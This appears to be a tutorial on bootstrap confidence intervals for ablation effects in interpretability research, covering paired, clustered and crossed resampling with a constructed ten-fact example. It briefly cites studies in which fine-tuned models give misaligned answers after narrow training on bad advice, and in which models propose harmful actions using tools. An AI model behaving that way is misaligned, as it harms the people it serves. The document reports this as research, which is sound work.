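# Bootstrap confidence intervals for ablation effects measured on few prompts

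## What an ablation effect is and what its interval claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. In ablation, one of its standard experiments, researchers disable one part of a language model, run the model again and measure how much its answers change. They usually average the change over a set of prompts, often only about 5 to 50. A confidence interval puts a range around that average to account for chance in which prompts were included. The bootstrap computes such a range by repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the original set.

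The practice goes back to a handful of papers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts who receives something in a sentence with two names. They traced this ability to 26 attention heads, which they identified largely by intervening on the model's internal activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) later gave practical advice on such interventions, based on their own experience, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

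### Disabling a component

A language model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for being the next token. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which its parts read from and add to. A component is any part that researchers can disable on its own. It may be an attention head, which carries information between positions, or an MLP layer, which transforms information at a single position. It may also be a learned feature, a direction in the model's internal numbers found by a separate training procedure.

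To disable a component, researchers overwrite its output with something else and let the rest of the model run on. The general name for this is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda keep the name mostly for outputs copied from another run, while Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, apply it to any replacement. In that wider sense, the usual kinds of ablation differ only in what goes in:

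- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) took this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the component had on another prompt, which may be a random one or a counterpart that differs from the original in one chosen respect.

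What an ablation measures depends on what replaces the component's output. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Replacing a component's output with its output on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, the sentence form and the request for a location, so an effect points to components that deal with the landmark. Replacing the output with zeros removes everything the component contributed, including whatever any English sentence would need. It can also give later layers an input unlike those they normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers regard zero ablation as more aggressive, since zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers. The same component can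 therefore show different effects under different methods, so a reported effect is specific to the method used.

### One prompt, two runs

Researchers mostly measure a change in the model's answer with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) point out in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that this equals the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. A logit difference of 2.0 means odds of e², about 7.4 to 1, for the right answer. At zero the two tokens are equally likely, and below zero the wrong one is more likely. A component that raises the scores of all cities equally doesn't change the difference, which is useful for studying how the model picks the right city. Mueller and colleagues also use the logit difference in their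 benchmark, though they concede that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure partly defines the task.

For one prompt, the ablation effect is

d = (logit difference without ablation) − (logit difference with ablation),

and for a study it is the average of d over the prompts. A positive d means that the component was helping the right answer. Some papers subtract the other way round, among them Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, so the same result appears there with a minus sign.

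Both runs use the same prompt, so d is a paired difference. Some facts are easier for the model than others, and the subtraction removes most of that variation, which has nothing to do with the component. The remaining variation, in how much the component matters from prompt to prompt, is large. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. They conclude that a component's effect is a random quantity that varies with the prompt and the counterpart. The target quantity, which an interval is meant to contain, is therefore the expected effect over all the prompts and counterparts that the study might have used.

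The following dataset is constructed: no model produced it. It has ten facts, with one prompt for each.

| Fact | Clean logit difference | Ablated logit difference | Effect d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
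| 10 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The mean effect is 1.00, so ablation shrinks the odds of the right answer by a factor of e, about 2.7, on (geometric) average. The median is 0.70. Fact 10 contributes 3.5 of the total of 10.0, and without it the mean would drop to 0.72. Relative to their mean, these effects vary about twice as much as those of the typical connection that Méloux and colleagues measured exactly.

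Pairing reduces the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the population value) even in a table this small. Treating the two middle columns as separate groups of ten prompts would give a standard error of about 0.46 for the mean difference, compared with 0.31 from the paired differences. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) uses the same paired design with an image model. Each of 35 images goes through the model with and without the ablation, and the bootstrap then resamples the images 10,000 times.

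### What "necessary" means

Papers often sum up a positive effect by calling the component necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the simplest definition, that a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Papers differ on how much of the behaviour must disappear. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies subject-verb agreement, mean ablation must bring the model's preference for the right verb form close to zero. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, counts components as necessary when ablating them makes the answer incorrect. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) requires only that suppressing a set of features makes reasoning worse, and says that it does not mean necessity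 in the logical sense.

These standards give different results on the constructed facts. Ablating the component makes every answer less secure, so the component passes the weakest test on all ten facts. By the wrong-answer test, it is necessary only for fact 6, where the model barely preferred the right answer before the ablation. The model's lead on fact 10 falls far more, but it still answers correctly. Its remaining lead of 0.3 might count as "close to zero", however. Necessity is therefore best read as an operational claim that the behaviour weakens or fails when researchers ablate this component, by this method, on this set of prompts.

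Sufficiency is a separate claim and needs a separate experiment. Researchers take a run without the behaviour, insert the component's output from a run with it, and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why this experiment and ablation can give different results. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, ablating either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, ablating only one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. The results can also differ in practice. In one condition of *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, restoring the selected components recovered about 85% of answers, but the components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples.

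A small ablation effect does not show that a component does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the head that normally performs the task. They cite a case in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the loss, so the measured effect was only the remaining 0.3. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes the extreme case of a component whose effect appears only once the primary circuit is gone. Using more prompts would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise but would not correct for the backup.

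A large effect is also ambiguous, because ablation can simply disrupt the model. Li and colleagues therefore score removal and recovery together, and say that "necessity" and "sufficiency" refer only to their tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to inferring "this component is the mechanism" from "patching this component shifts the output", because other pathways may be able to produce the same shift. A confidence interval can't settle whether the component is the mechanism, since it deals with the choice of prompts and takes the intervention as given.

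### Why there are so few prompts

Someone has to design a matched counterpart for each prompt, changing one respect and keeping the rest. Mueller and colleagues fixed a counterpart for every item in their benchmark because the counterpart largely defines the task. The model must also be able to answer the prompt. GPT-2 small got 6% of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions right, and at that rate the full set of 260 would leave about 16 usable prompts. Exact measurements also take a lot of computation. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per connection and prompt to get exact effects for every connection in a model, and they limited their own exact measurements to GPT-2 small.

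Researchers can avoid small samples when a program can fill names or numbers into a sentence template. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 two-name sentences and about 75,000 arithmetic questions. Factual prompts are harder to multiply, because rewording a question about the Colosseum does not produce a second fact.

### Redrawing the prompts

Suppose the ten facts were drawn at random from a large pool of similar facts. With unlimited time, researchers could draw ten new facts, ablate the component, record the mean effect, and repeat this a few thousand times. The distribution of those means, called the sampling distribution, would show how much a ten-fact result can vary depending on which facts happen to be drawn.

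Nobody can do this, because the pool is unknown or would take too much work to measure. The bootstrap instead relies on what Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the plug-in principle, which substitutes an estimate for whatever is unknown. The ten observed facts stand in for the whole pool, each with probability one tenth, and drawing ten facts from them with replacement imitates a new study. Each fact goes back before the next draw, so some turn up more than once and others not at all.

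One such draw might give facts 3, 10, 1, 7, 7, 2, 10, 5, 8 and 4. Their effects add up to 11.9, for a mean of 1.19. Another might give 6, 2, 9, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3, 5 and 2, with no fact 10 and a mean of 0.67. The model does not need to be run again because the effects are already in the table. Ten facts allow 92,378 different resamples if order does not count, but a computer usually draws only a random selection of them. Hesterberg considers 1,000 enough for a rough answer and recommends 10,000 or more where accuracy matters. The simplest interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting means.

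The resampled means cluster around the observed mean, 1.00, and not around the unknown population value, so resampling indicates how precise the estimate is but cannot improve it. Hesterberg stresses that it also does not overcome the weakness of a small sample. Fact 10 is missing from about 35% of resamples and appears at least twice in about 26%, so a good part of the spread depends on that one fact. With only ten values, we cannot tell whether facts like it make up a hundredth of the pool, in which case the sample has too many of them, or a fifth, in which case it has too few.

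The bootstrap also needs a pool of different prompts that could have been drawn. Li and colleagues compared two ways of selecting attention heads on four kinds of prompt. For three kinds, the rules fixed the prompt completely, so every run had the same input, and they reported the differences without an interval for prompt sampling. Only the fourth kind, with symbols in random order, had distinct prompts to resample, and there the bootstrap gave a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.065. Even then, the interval assumes random sampling, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out for so-called non-parametric methods in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If researchers pick ten famous landmarks by hand, they have at best a sample of facts about famous landmarks.

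### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the target quantity in 95% of repeated studies. That percentage is the procedure's coverage. In the constructed example, suppose 1,000 teams each draw their own ten facts from the same pool and ablate the same component of the same model in the same way. If the procedure's coverage is 95% as claimed, about 950 of their intervals will contain the mean effect for the whole pool, but no team can tell from this whether its own interval is one of them.

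Once the team has its numbers, the true value and the reported interval are both fixed, so the interval either contains the value or does not. The common reading, that the true value lies in the reported interval with 95% probability, is therefore wrong. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the error with a deliberately silly procedure that takes two observations and reports the whole number line if the first is larger and an empty interval otherwise. This procedure has exactly 50% coverage, yet anyone who looks at the result knows for certain whether it contains the true value. Small ablation studies can have a milder form of this problem. If a sample happens to include none of the strongly affected facts, its mean will be low and, because the remaining effects are similar, its interval will be narrow, so some of the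 intervals that miss the true value will look the most precise.

Training does not reliably prevent the mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical education. Calculating the probability that a particular interval contains the true effect requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution describing which effect sizes were plausible before the data were collected.

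Statisticians disagree about what a single confidence interval tells us. Greenland and colleagues treat it as a range of effect sizes that are more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided that every assumption holds. Morey and colleagues argue that the theory of confidence intervals does not support this reading, and that a narrow interval does not necessarily mean a precise estimate. For a mean effect, the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The width of a bootstrap interval is informative because it comes from the spread of the observed effects, but the 95% label adds no guarantee about that particular interval.

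The interval also predicts the next study's estimate less reliably than its 95% level suggests. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two studies of equal precision estimate the same quantity under ideal conditions, the first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time. The interval is even less reliable for predicting the effect for a single new fact, because it describes the mean. In the constructed data, the mean is 1.00, while individual effects range from 0.2 to 3.5.

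## Choosing what to resample: facts, templates, paraphrases or runs

In the constructed example, each fact has one prompt, so resampling facts is the same as resampling prompts. In many studies, however, researchers reword each fact several times, insert the same facts into several templates, or have the model answer each prompt repeatedly. A table with hundreds of rows may then cover only ten facts. A bootstrap program will resample the rows of any table, so the researchers have to decide which rows to treat as a group.

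The resampling unit should be whatever the researchers drew independently from the population their claim is about. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) similarly recommends grouping benchmark questions by the "unit of randomization". If a benchmark has six questions about one passage, its makers chose the passage and the questions came with it, so the passage is the unit. Likewise, five prompts about the Colosseum come from one decision to include it, so the Colosseum is the unit. The unit also depends on the population, because the same data can support claims about other facts, other wordings or other runs, and each claim needs a different bootstrap.

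| Design | Draw with replacement | Keep together | The interval generalises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per fact | Facts | The runs with and without ablation | Other facts, asked in the same way |
| Several paraphrases per fact | Facts | All paraphrases of a fact | Other facts, averaged over similar paraphrases |
| Every fact in every template | Facts and templates, separately | The two runs of each fact-template pair | Other facts in other templates |
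| Repeated runs on fixed prompts | Runs, within each prompt | The full set of prompts | Other runs on the same prompts |

### One prompt per fact

When each fact has one prompt, researchers resample whole rows of the table, each with its effect d, because resampling the clean and ablated columns separately would break the pairing. The interval then applies to other facts from the same pool, asked in the same wording. If all ten prompts have the form "The [landmark] is in", the interval does not measure whether the component matters as much with other wordings.

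Even here, the rows may not be independent. Suppose the researchers first picked three relations, such as landmark to city, country to capital and company to founder, and then wrote three or four facts for each. They can resample facts within each relation if their claim is only about those three relations, but for a claim about factual recall in general, the independent draws are the relations, and there are only three.

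*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for judging allocation policies from existing data, involved a similar choice. Its results came from five datasets with two policies each, so the bootstrap could redraw either the five datasets or the ten dataset-policy combinations. The finer grouping gave narrower intervals, as expected with more units. The five-dataset intervals were also narrow, but according to the paper, this only reflects how similar the datasets' results were and is not evidence of a large effective sample.

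### Several paraphrases per fact

Now suppose the researchers write five paraphrases of each fact, which gives them 50 effects. The cluster bootstrap draws ten facts with replacement, takes all five effects of each fact it draws, averages the 50 numbers and repeats this thousands of times. A fact drawn twice contributes ten effects. When every fact has the same number of paraphrases, averaging each fact's five effects first and bootstrapping the ten averages gives the same result.

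Resampling paraphrases within each fact as well is unnecessary. The ten per-fact averages already differ partly because of the particular wordings, so this second step would count that variation twice.

Some analyses fit a regression to each resample instead of taking an average. The program must then treat two copies of the same fact as separate clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this with 20 test items and 84 model responses to each, spread over paraphrases, contexts and models. For each resample, it drew 20 items, kept all 84 responses to each item drawn, and gave each draw a new identifier so that duplicates would not merge into one large cluster.

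### What ignoring the clusters costs

If each row of the constructed table appeared five times, as if five paraphrases of each fact had produced identical effects, the mean would still be 1.00. But the usual formula applied to the 50 rows would give a standard error of 0.13 instead of 0.31, although the copies contain no new information. An ordinary bootstrap over the 50 rows would understate the standard error in the same way.

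Real paraphrases fall somewhere between identical copies and unrelated prompts. To calculate the error, let there be m facts with k paraphrases each. Every effect has variance σ², two effects of the same fact have correlation r, and effects of different facts are uncorrelated. The sum of the k effects of one fact involves k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is

kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = kσ²[1 + (k − 1)r].

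The facts are independent, so the variance of the total is m times this. Dividing by (mk)², the square of the number of prompts, gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ² / mk) × [1 + (k − 1)r].

The factor before the bracket is the variance that mk independent prompts would give. Survey statisticians call the bracketed factor the design effect. With 10 facts, 5 paraphrases of each and r = 0.6, it equals 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 50 prompts therefore give only as much precision as 50/3.4, or about 15, independent ones, and the naive interval is too narrow by a factor of √3.4 = 1.84. The effective number of prompts falls from 50 at r = 0 to 10 at r = 1.

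If some facts have more paraphrases than others, k is replaced by the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of prompts. A few heavily reworded facts can then make the penalty much larger than it would be if calculated from the average k. Researchers need a rough value of r to plan a study, but not to compute the interval, because redrawing whole facts already accounts for it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had earlier proposed a formula-based version of the same correction for model evaluations. His clustered standard error, which he took over from the social sciences, has a form for paired comparisons of two models. It carries over directly if the "two models" are the same model with and without ablation. One adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each fact, squares each of these sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by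 the number of prompts. On the constructed table this gives 0.295, and it gives 0.295 again after the fivefold copying, so the copies no longer create false precision. (The earlier figure of 0.31 is slightly larger because it divides the squared deviations by nine instead of ten.)

Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. MGSM, which has each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, is the closest to a set of paraphrases, and its ratio was 1.88. Solving the design effect formula for r gives r ≈ 0.28. That value is for right and wrong answers across translations, so it is at best a rough guide to how ablation effects vary between English paraphrases.

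*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for these calculations that handles pairing and clustering, and notes that every routine in it is decades old. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, but he is writing about evaluations with many questions. Ablation studies are usually much smaller, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using such large-sample formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points.

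### More facts or more paraphrases

The variance of the mean can also be written as

Var(mean) = (σ² / m) × [r + (1 − r)/k].

Adding paraphrases shrinks only the second term in the bracket, while adding facts shrinks the whole expression. At r = 0.6, ten facts can never give more precision than about 17 independent prompts (10/0.6), however many paraphrases each has. The table shows four ways to divide 50 prompts, also at r = 0.6.

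| Facts | Paraphrases per fact | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.6 | 31 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.4 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.4 | 8 |

For a study that starts with ten facts and one prompt for each, adding forty paraphrases improves precision about as much as adding five facts. But new facts are usually harder to find than new wordings. If finding a fact takes c times as much work as writing and running one prompt, the variance for a fixed amount of work is lowest with k = √(c(1 − r)/r) paraphrases per fact. With c = 10 and r = 0.6, k is 2.6, so two or three paraphrases per fact would be about right.

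Besides improving precision, averaging over several paraphrases makes the result reflect the fact more than the wording of one sentence, which may happen to suit the component. Rewording can also change which components a circuit search selects, but that is a separate problem.

### How few independent units large studies can have

Several studies from 2026 have many times more responses than independent units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigates why training a model on narrowly bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf groups each question with its paraphrases and all the model's answers, and resamples "the cluster and never the row". In one measurement, 5,200 answers come from only 8 questions.

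In an experiment that resembles an ablation, Nadaf removes a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout the training on bad advice. Without the removal, 27.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6% based on 83 questions. If all 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have run from about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide. The choice of unit doesn't affect the conclusion here, because the removal reduced the rate to zero. Nadaf also admits departing from the rule once, in a set of tests on 195 rows from 75 questions, and says the proper intervals there would be wider.

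Prompts with different content can also belong in the same resampling unit. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) shift a model's activations along a chosen direction and count how often it then proposes a harmful action using its software tools. Each condition has 800 responses, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four runs each. Some scenarios are closely related requests, so they grouped the 40 scenarios into 19 families and resampled whole families 10,000 times. For one Llama model, the intervention lowered the rate of harmful actions by 26.5 percentage points, with an interval from 20.4 to 31.6.

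Each family supplies an average of 42 of the 800 responses. Even a correlation of 0.1 within families would therefore produce a design effect of about 5, making the 800 responses equivalent to about 160 independent ones. Bonás and colleagues add that requests in different families can share a theme, so the 19 families are not fully independent either.

The two studies weight clusters of unequal size differently. Bonás and colleagues average over all responses, which gives large families more influence, whereas Nadaf averages within each question first, so every question counts equally. These methods estimate different quantities, so the estimate can change as well as its interval. Nadaf reports one contrast both ways, and its magnitude is just under 3% smaller with questions as the unit than with rows. The difference could be larger in an ablation study that has ten paraphrases of its most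 strongly affected fact and two of every other.

Clusters can also arise by accident. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had language models answer surveys as 500 simulated people, each described by four demographic attributes. Many descriptions were identical, so the 500 people produced only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Resampling distinct prompts instead of people widened the median interval by a factor of 2.27.

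Doudkin compares this with what would happen if identical prompts always received identical answers. With 118 prompts, the intervals would then widen by a factor of √(500/118), or about 2. The factor was lower on an American survey about life events, between 1.65 and 1.95, because answers to the same prompt varied somewhat. On two British surveys it was around 3. All twenty of his clustered intervals still excluded zero, so his conclusions held. In ablation studies, filling a template from short lists of names or places can create the same kind of duplicates, which researchers can easily check for by counting the distinct prompts.

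### Facts crossed with templates

Paraphrases belong to one fact, while a template is shared by all of them. If researchers insert ten facts into four templates, they get a table with ten rows and four columns, and anything peculiar to one template affects a whole column. The effect for fact i in template j can be written as

d_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij,

where μ is the overall mean, a_i is the fact's departure from it, b_j is the template's departure, and e_ij is whatever is specific to the combination. If these departures have variances A, B and E, the variance of the mean over m facts and t templates is

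A/m + B/t + E/(mt).

Resampling facts alone uses the same four templates every time, so the interval omits the term B/t. This is correct if the claim concerns only those four templates, which statisticians then call fixed. If the claim concerns wording in general, the interval is too narrow, and it understates the uncertainty more as researchers add facts. With the constructed values A = 0.9, B = 0.16 and E = 0.2, the standard error for ten facts and four templates is 0.37, but resampling facts alone gives about 0.31. With 100 facts and the same four templates, the standard error is 0.22, but resampling facts alone gives about 0.10.

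Pairing removes differences in how easy each template makes the question, but it does not remove b_j, which measures how much the component matters when the question comes in a given template.

The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised the same mistake in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters would test a sample of people on a sample of words, allow for chance only in the choice of people, and draw conclusions about language in general. Strictly, their results applied only to other people reading the same words. Clark proposed calculating one test statistic across people, F1, and another across words, F2, and combining them as min F′ = F1F2/(F1 + F2). This is a lower bound on a statistic that treats both people and words as samples.

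The choice of unit can change whether an effect is significant. In an example from Schuurman (2011), an effect was significant across people and marginally significant across words, but min F′, which combines the two tests, gave a p-value of 0.195. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, testing across people alone or words alone produced at least ten times as many false positives as intended in extreme cases. Min F′ was very conservative when the words differed little or when the treatment affected everyone similarly.

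In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) objected to how researchers had applied Clark's argument. As Schuurman summarises it, a test across people is enough when the experimenters have carefully matched the words between conditions or rotated them through the conditions. An ablation study matches its prompts perfectly, because each prompt appears both with and without the ablation. The analysis still needs to treat the templates as a sample if the ablation effect varies between them and the claim extends to other templates.

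A bootstrap for crossed tables has to resample both rows and columns. Owen's method, from *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), draws rows with replacement, separately draws columns with replacement, and fills the new table with the values where they intersect. In the example, each resample draws ten facts and four templates. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) uses participants and test items to show how repeated draws multiply. If a participant is drawn twice and an item three times, every observation of that pair appears six times.

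The same paper cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. Owen's method is conservative, so it tends to make the interval too wide. The number of times a given fact or template appears in a resample has a variance of about 1, so the bootstrap reproduces the terms A/m and B/t. A cell's count is the product of its fact's count and its template's count, and this product has a variance of about 3, so the bootstrap gives roughly 3E/(mt) instead of the correct E/(mt).

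This excess is usually small because E/(mt) is usually the smallest of the three terms. In the ten-by-four example, it would raise the standard error by about 4%. In the worst case, where facts and templates have no systematic differences, the interval is about 1.7 times too wide. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) later proved that the method is valid for means and many other statistics as the numbers of rows and columns grow.

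Four templates are far from that limit. Resampling four values understates their variance by a quarter on average, which in the example more than cancels the excess. With two or three templates, it is better to report the effect for each one and restrict the claim to those templates.

### Repeated runs on fixed prompts

Rerunning the same model on the same prompt gives the same logits, apart from tiny numerical differences, so repeated runs add no information about a plain ablation effect. Random variation arises when the model generates answers by random sampling, when the replacement activations come from a randomly chosen counterpart, or when researchers retrain a model from a different random seed.

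For sampled answers, Miller divides the variance of an average score over n questions into two parts:

Var(mean) = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n.

Collecting K answers per question divides only the second part by K. In his example, answers are right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is spread evenly. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Answers to the same question form a cluster, just as paraphrases do, and r = 1/3 in this example. If the claim is about other questions, researchers should average the answers to each question and resample questions.

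Researchers can instead keep every prompt and resample the runs within it. The resulting interval shows how much the result might move if the same prompts were run again, and it can be very narrow. In part of his study, Doudkin sent a model the same demographic description 500 times and resampled the answers to estimate how much the error in the survey results fell when the model gave a probability for each option instead of choosing options. One interval for this reduction ran from 11.97 to 12.11 percentage points. When he reworded the question and its options and collected new answers, the reduction was 13.58 points. He did this for six combinations of model and description, and in all six the new reduction fell outside the original interval.

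Labels on published charts can leave it unclear what was resampled. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, statsforevals quotes an Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, this means resampling runs on fixed problems, but statsforevals complains that the label does not specify exactly what Anthropic computed.

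If each fact has its own randomly drawn counterparts, they belong to that fact's cluster, as paraphrases do. If all facts share the same few counterparts, the counterparts form the columns of a crossed table, as templates do, and resampling only the facts treats the counterparts as fixed.

Resampling prompts shows how a result might change with other prompts, but not how it might change if the model were retrained. Some of Nadaf's results are differences between separately trained models, so Nadaf estimated the variation between training runs from the models trained with several seeds and added it to the intervals. Most ablation studies examine a single released model. They have no other training runs to resample, so their intervals apply only to that model, not to others trained the same way.

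## Computing the interval for an average effect

Once researchers have chosen the resampling unit, a few lines of code compute the interval. For a study of n facts, the steps are:

1. Run the model on every prompt with and without the ablation, and compute d for each fact. If a fact has several paraphrases, average their effects.
2. Draw n facts at random, with replacement, from the n facts in the study.
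3. Recompute the whole statistic on the facts drawn, exactly as on the original data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and keep every result.
5. Read the interval off the stored results.

For the mean effect and the simplest kind of interval, this becomes:

```
d = clean - ablated                  # one value per fact
n = length(d)
for b = 1 to 10000:
    rows = draw n numbers from 1..n, with replacement
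    est[b] = mean(d[rows])
lower = 2.5th percentile of est
upper = 97.5th percentile of est
```

Each draw must contain n facts, because the spread of the results depends on the number drawn. Drawing 40 facts at a time from the ten in the constructed example would halve the standard error to about 0.15. Hesterberg recommends such draws only for predicting what a larger study might achieve, since an interval based on them would be narrower than the data justify.

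For a mean, step 3 is a single average, but other statistics need more computation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives each attention head a score that combines many trials. To get an interval for a head's score, it resamples the trials 1,000 times and recalculates the score each time.

Researchers also need to save the per-prompt values of the statistic they report. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* reports a headline effect, a standardised difference of 0.95 in attention weights, without a bootstrap interval because the available files held only a related measure. Bootstrapping that measure gave an effect of 0.04 with an interval from −0.30 to 0.40, which can't be used to judge the uncertainty of the 0.95.

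### Drawing clean and ablated scores together

Step 2 draws facts, so each fact's clean score stays paired with its ablated score. Drawing ten clean scores and ten ablated scores separately would treat them as two unrelated groups. Hesterberg rightly draws separately when comparing half-hours of television on basic and extended cable channels, because those groups are unrelated.

The difference in the standard error comes from the covariance between the two scores:

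Var(d) = Var(clean) + Var(ablated) − 2 Cov(clean, ablated).

For the ten facts, the variance of the paired differences is 1.07 + 1.05 − 2 × 0.57 = 0.97 after rounding, so the paired standard error is √(0.97/10) = 0.31. Drawing the two sets of values separately would omit the covariance term, raising the standard error to √(2.12/10) = 0.46 and making the interval about one and a half times as wide.

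Nearly all of the covariance comes from fact 6, on which the model does badly in both runs. Drawing the clean and ablated scores separately might include fact 6's clean score of 0.1 four times and its ablated score of −0.7 not at all. The resulting difference would partly reflect how hard fact 6 is.

This mistake is easy to make with SciPy, a widely used Python library, because its `bootstrap` function defaults to `paired=False`. If researchers pass it the clean and ablated scores as two samples, it resamples each one separately. They can avoid this by setting `paired=True` or, more simply, by passing the single list of effects d.

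### Student's t interval

The standard interval for a mean needs no resampling. If s is the standard deviation of the effects, it is

mean ± t × s/√n,

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Dalitz (2018), in *Construction of Confidence Intervals*, derives it from the ratio (sample mean − true mean)/(s/√n). If the effects are normally distributed, this ratio follows the t distribution whatever the true mean is. The interval collects the true means for which the observed ratio would fall in the middle 95% of that distribution.

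For ten facts, t is 2.262, so the interval is 1.00 ± 2.262 × 0.311, or [0.30, 1.70]. The normal distribution's 1.96 would give [0.39, 1.61]. The larger multiplier allows for error in s, which is also estimated from only ten facts.

The t interval always extends equally far on both sides of the mean, but the constructed effects are asymmetric. The effect for fact 10 is 2.5 above the mean, while no effect is more than 0.8 below it. This asymmetry affects most of the bootstrap intervals, in different ways and to different degrees.

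### The percentile interval and its reversed form

The pseudocode computes the percentile interval by sorting the 10,000 resampled means and cutting off the lowest and highest 250. For the ten facts, this gives about [0.52, 1.65], which extends 0.48 below the mean and 0.65 above it.

The percentile interval has the advantage of not depending on the scale. Ablation shrinks the odds by a factor of 2.7 here, and the percentile interval for that factor is e^0.52 to e^1.65, or about 1.7 to 5.2. A t interval calculated directly for the factor, with an approximate standard error of 0.85, would run from 0.8 to 4.6. It would include 1, meaning no effect, even though the t interval in logits excludes zero. Hesterberg shows the same reversal with a medical risk ratio, and warns that analysts can choose whichever scale gives the answer they want when the interval depends on it.

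However, the percentile interval is too narrow in small samples, for two reasons. The bootstrap treats the ten facts as the whole population, so its standard error is 0.295 instead of 0.311. The percentile interval also has no equivalent of the t distribution's larger multiplier. Hesterberg calculates that at n = 10 these two problems shrink the interval by factors of 0.949 and 0.866, so for symmetric data it would be 82% as wide as the t interval.

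Resampling within groups makes the first problem worse. If researchers resample three facts within each relation, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √(2/3), or 0.82, however many relations there are. Hesterberg describes an extreme case, a British survey of welfare fraud with two people in each group, where the factor was √(1/2). His two remedies are to draw one fact fewer than each group contains, or to use the "bootknife", which leaves out one randomly chosen fact from each group and then draws a full-sized sample from the rest.

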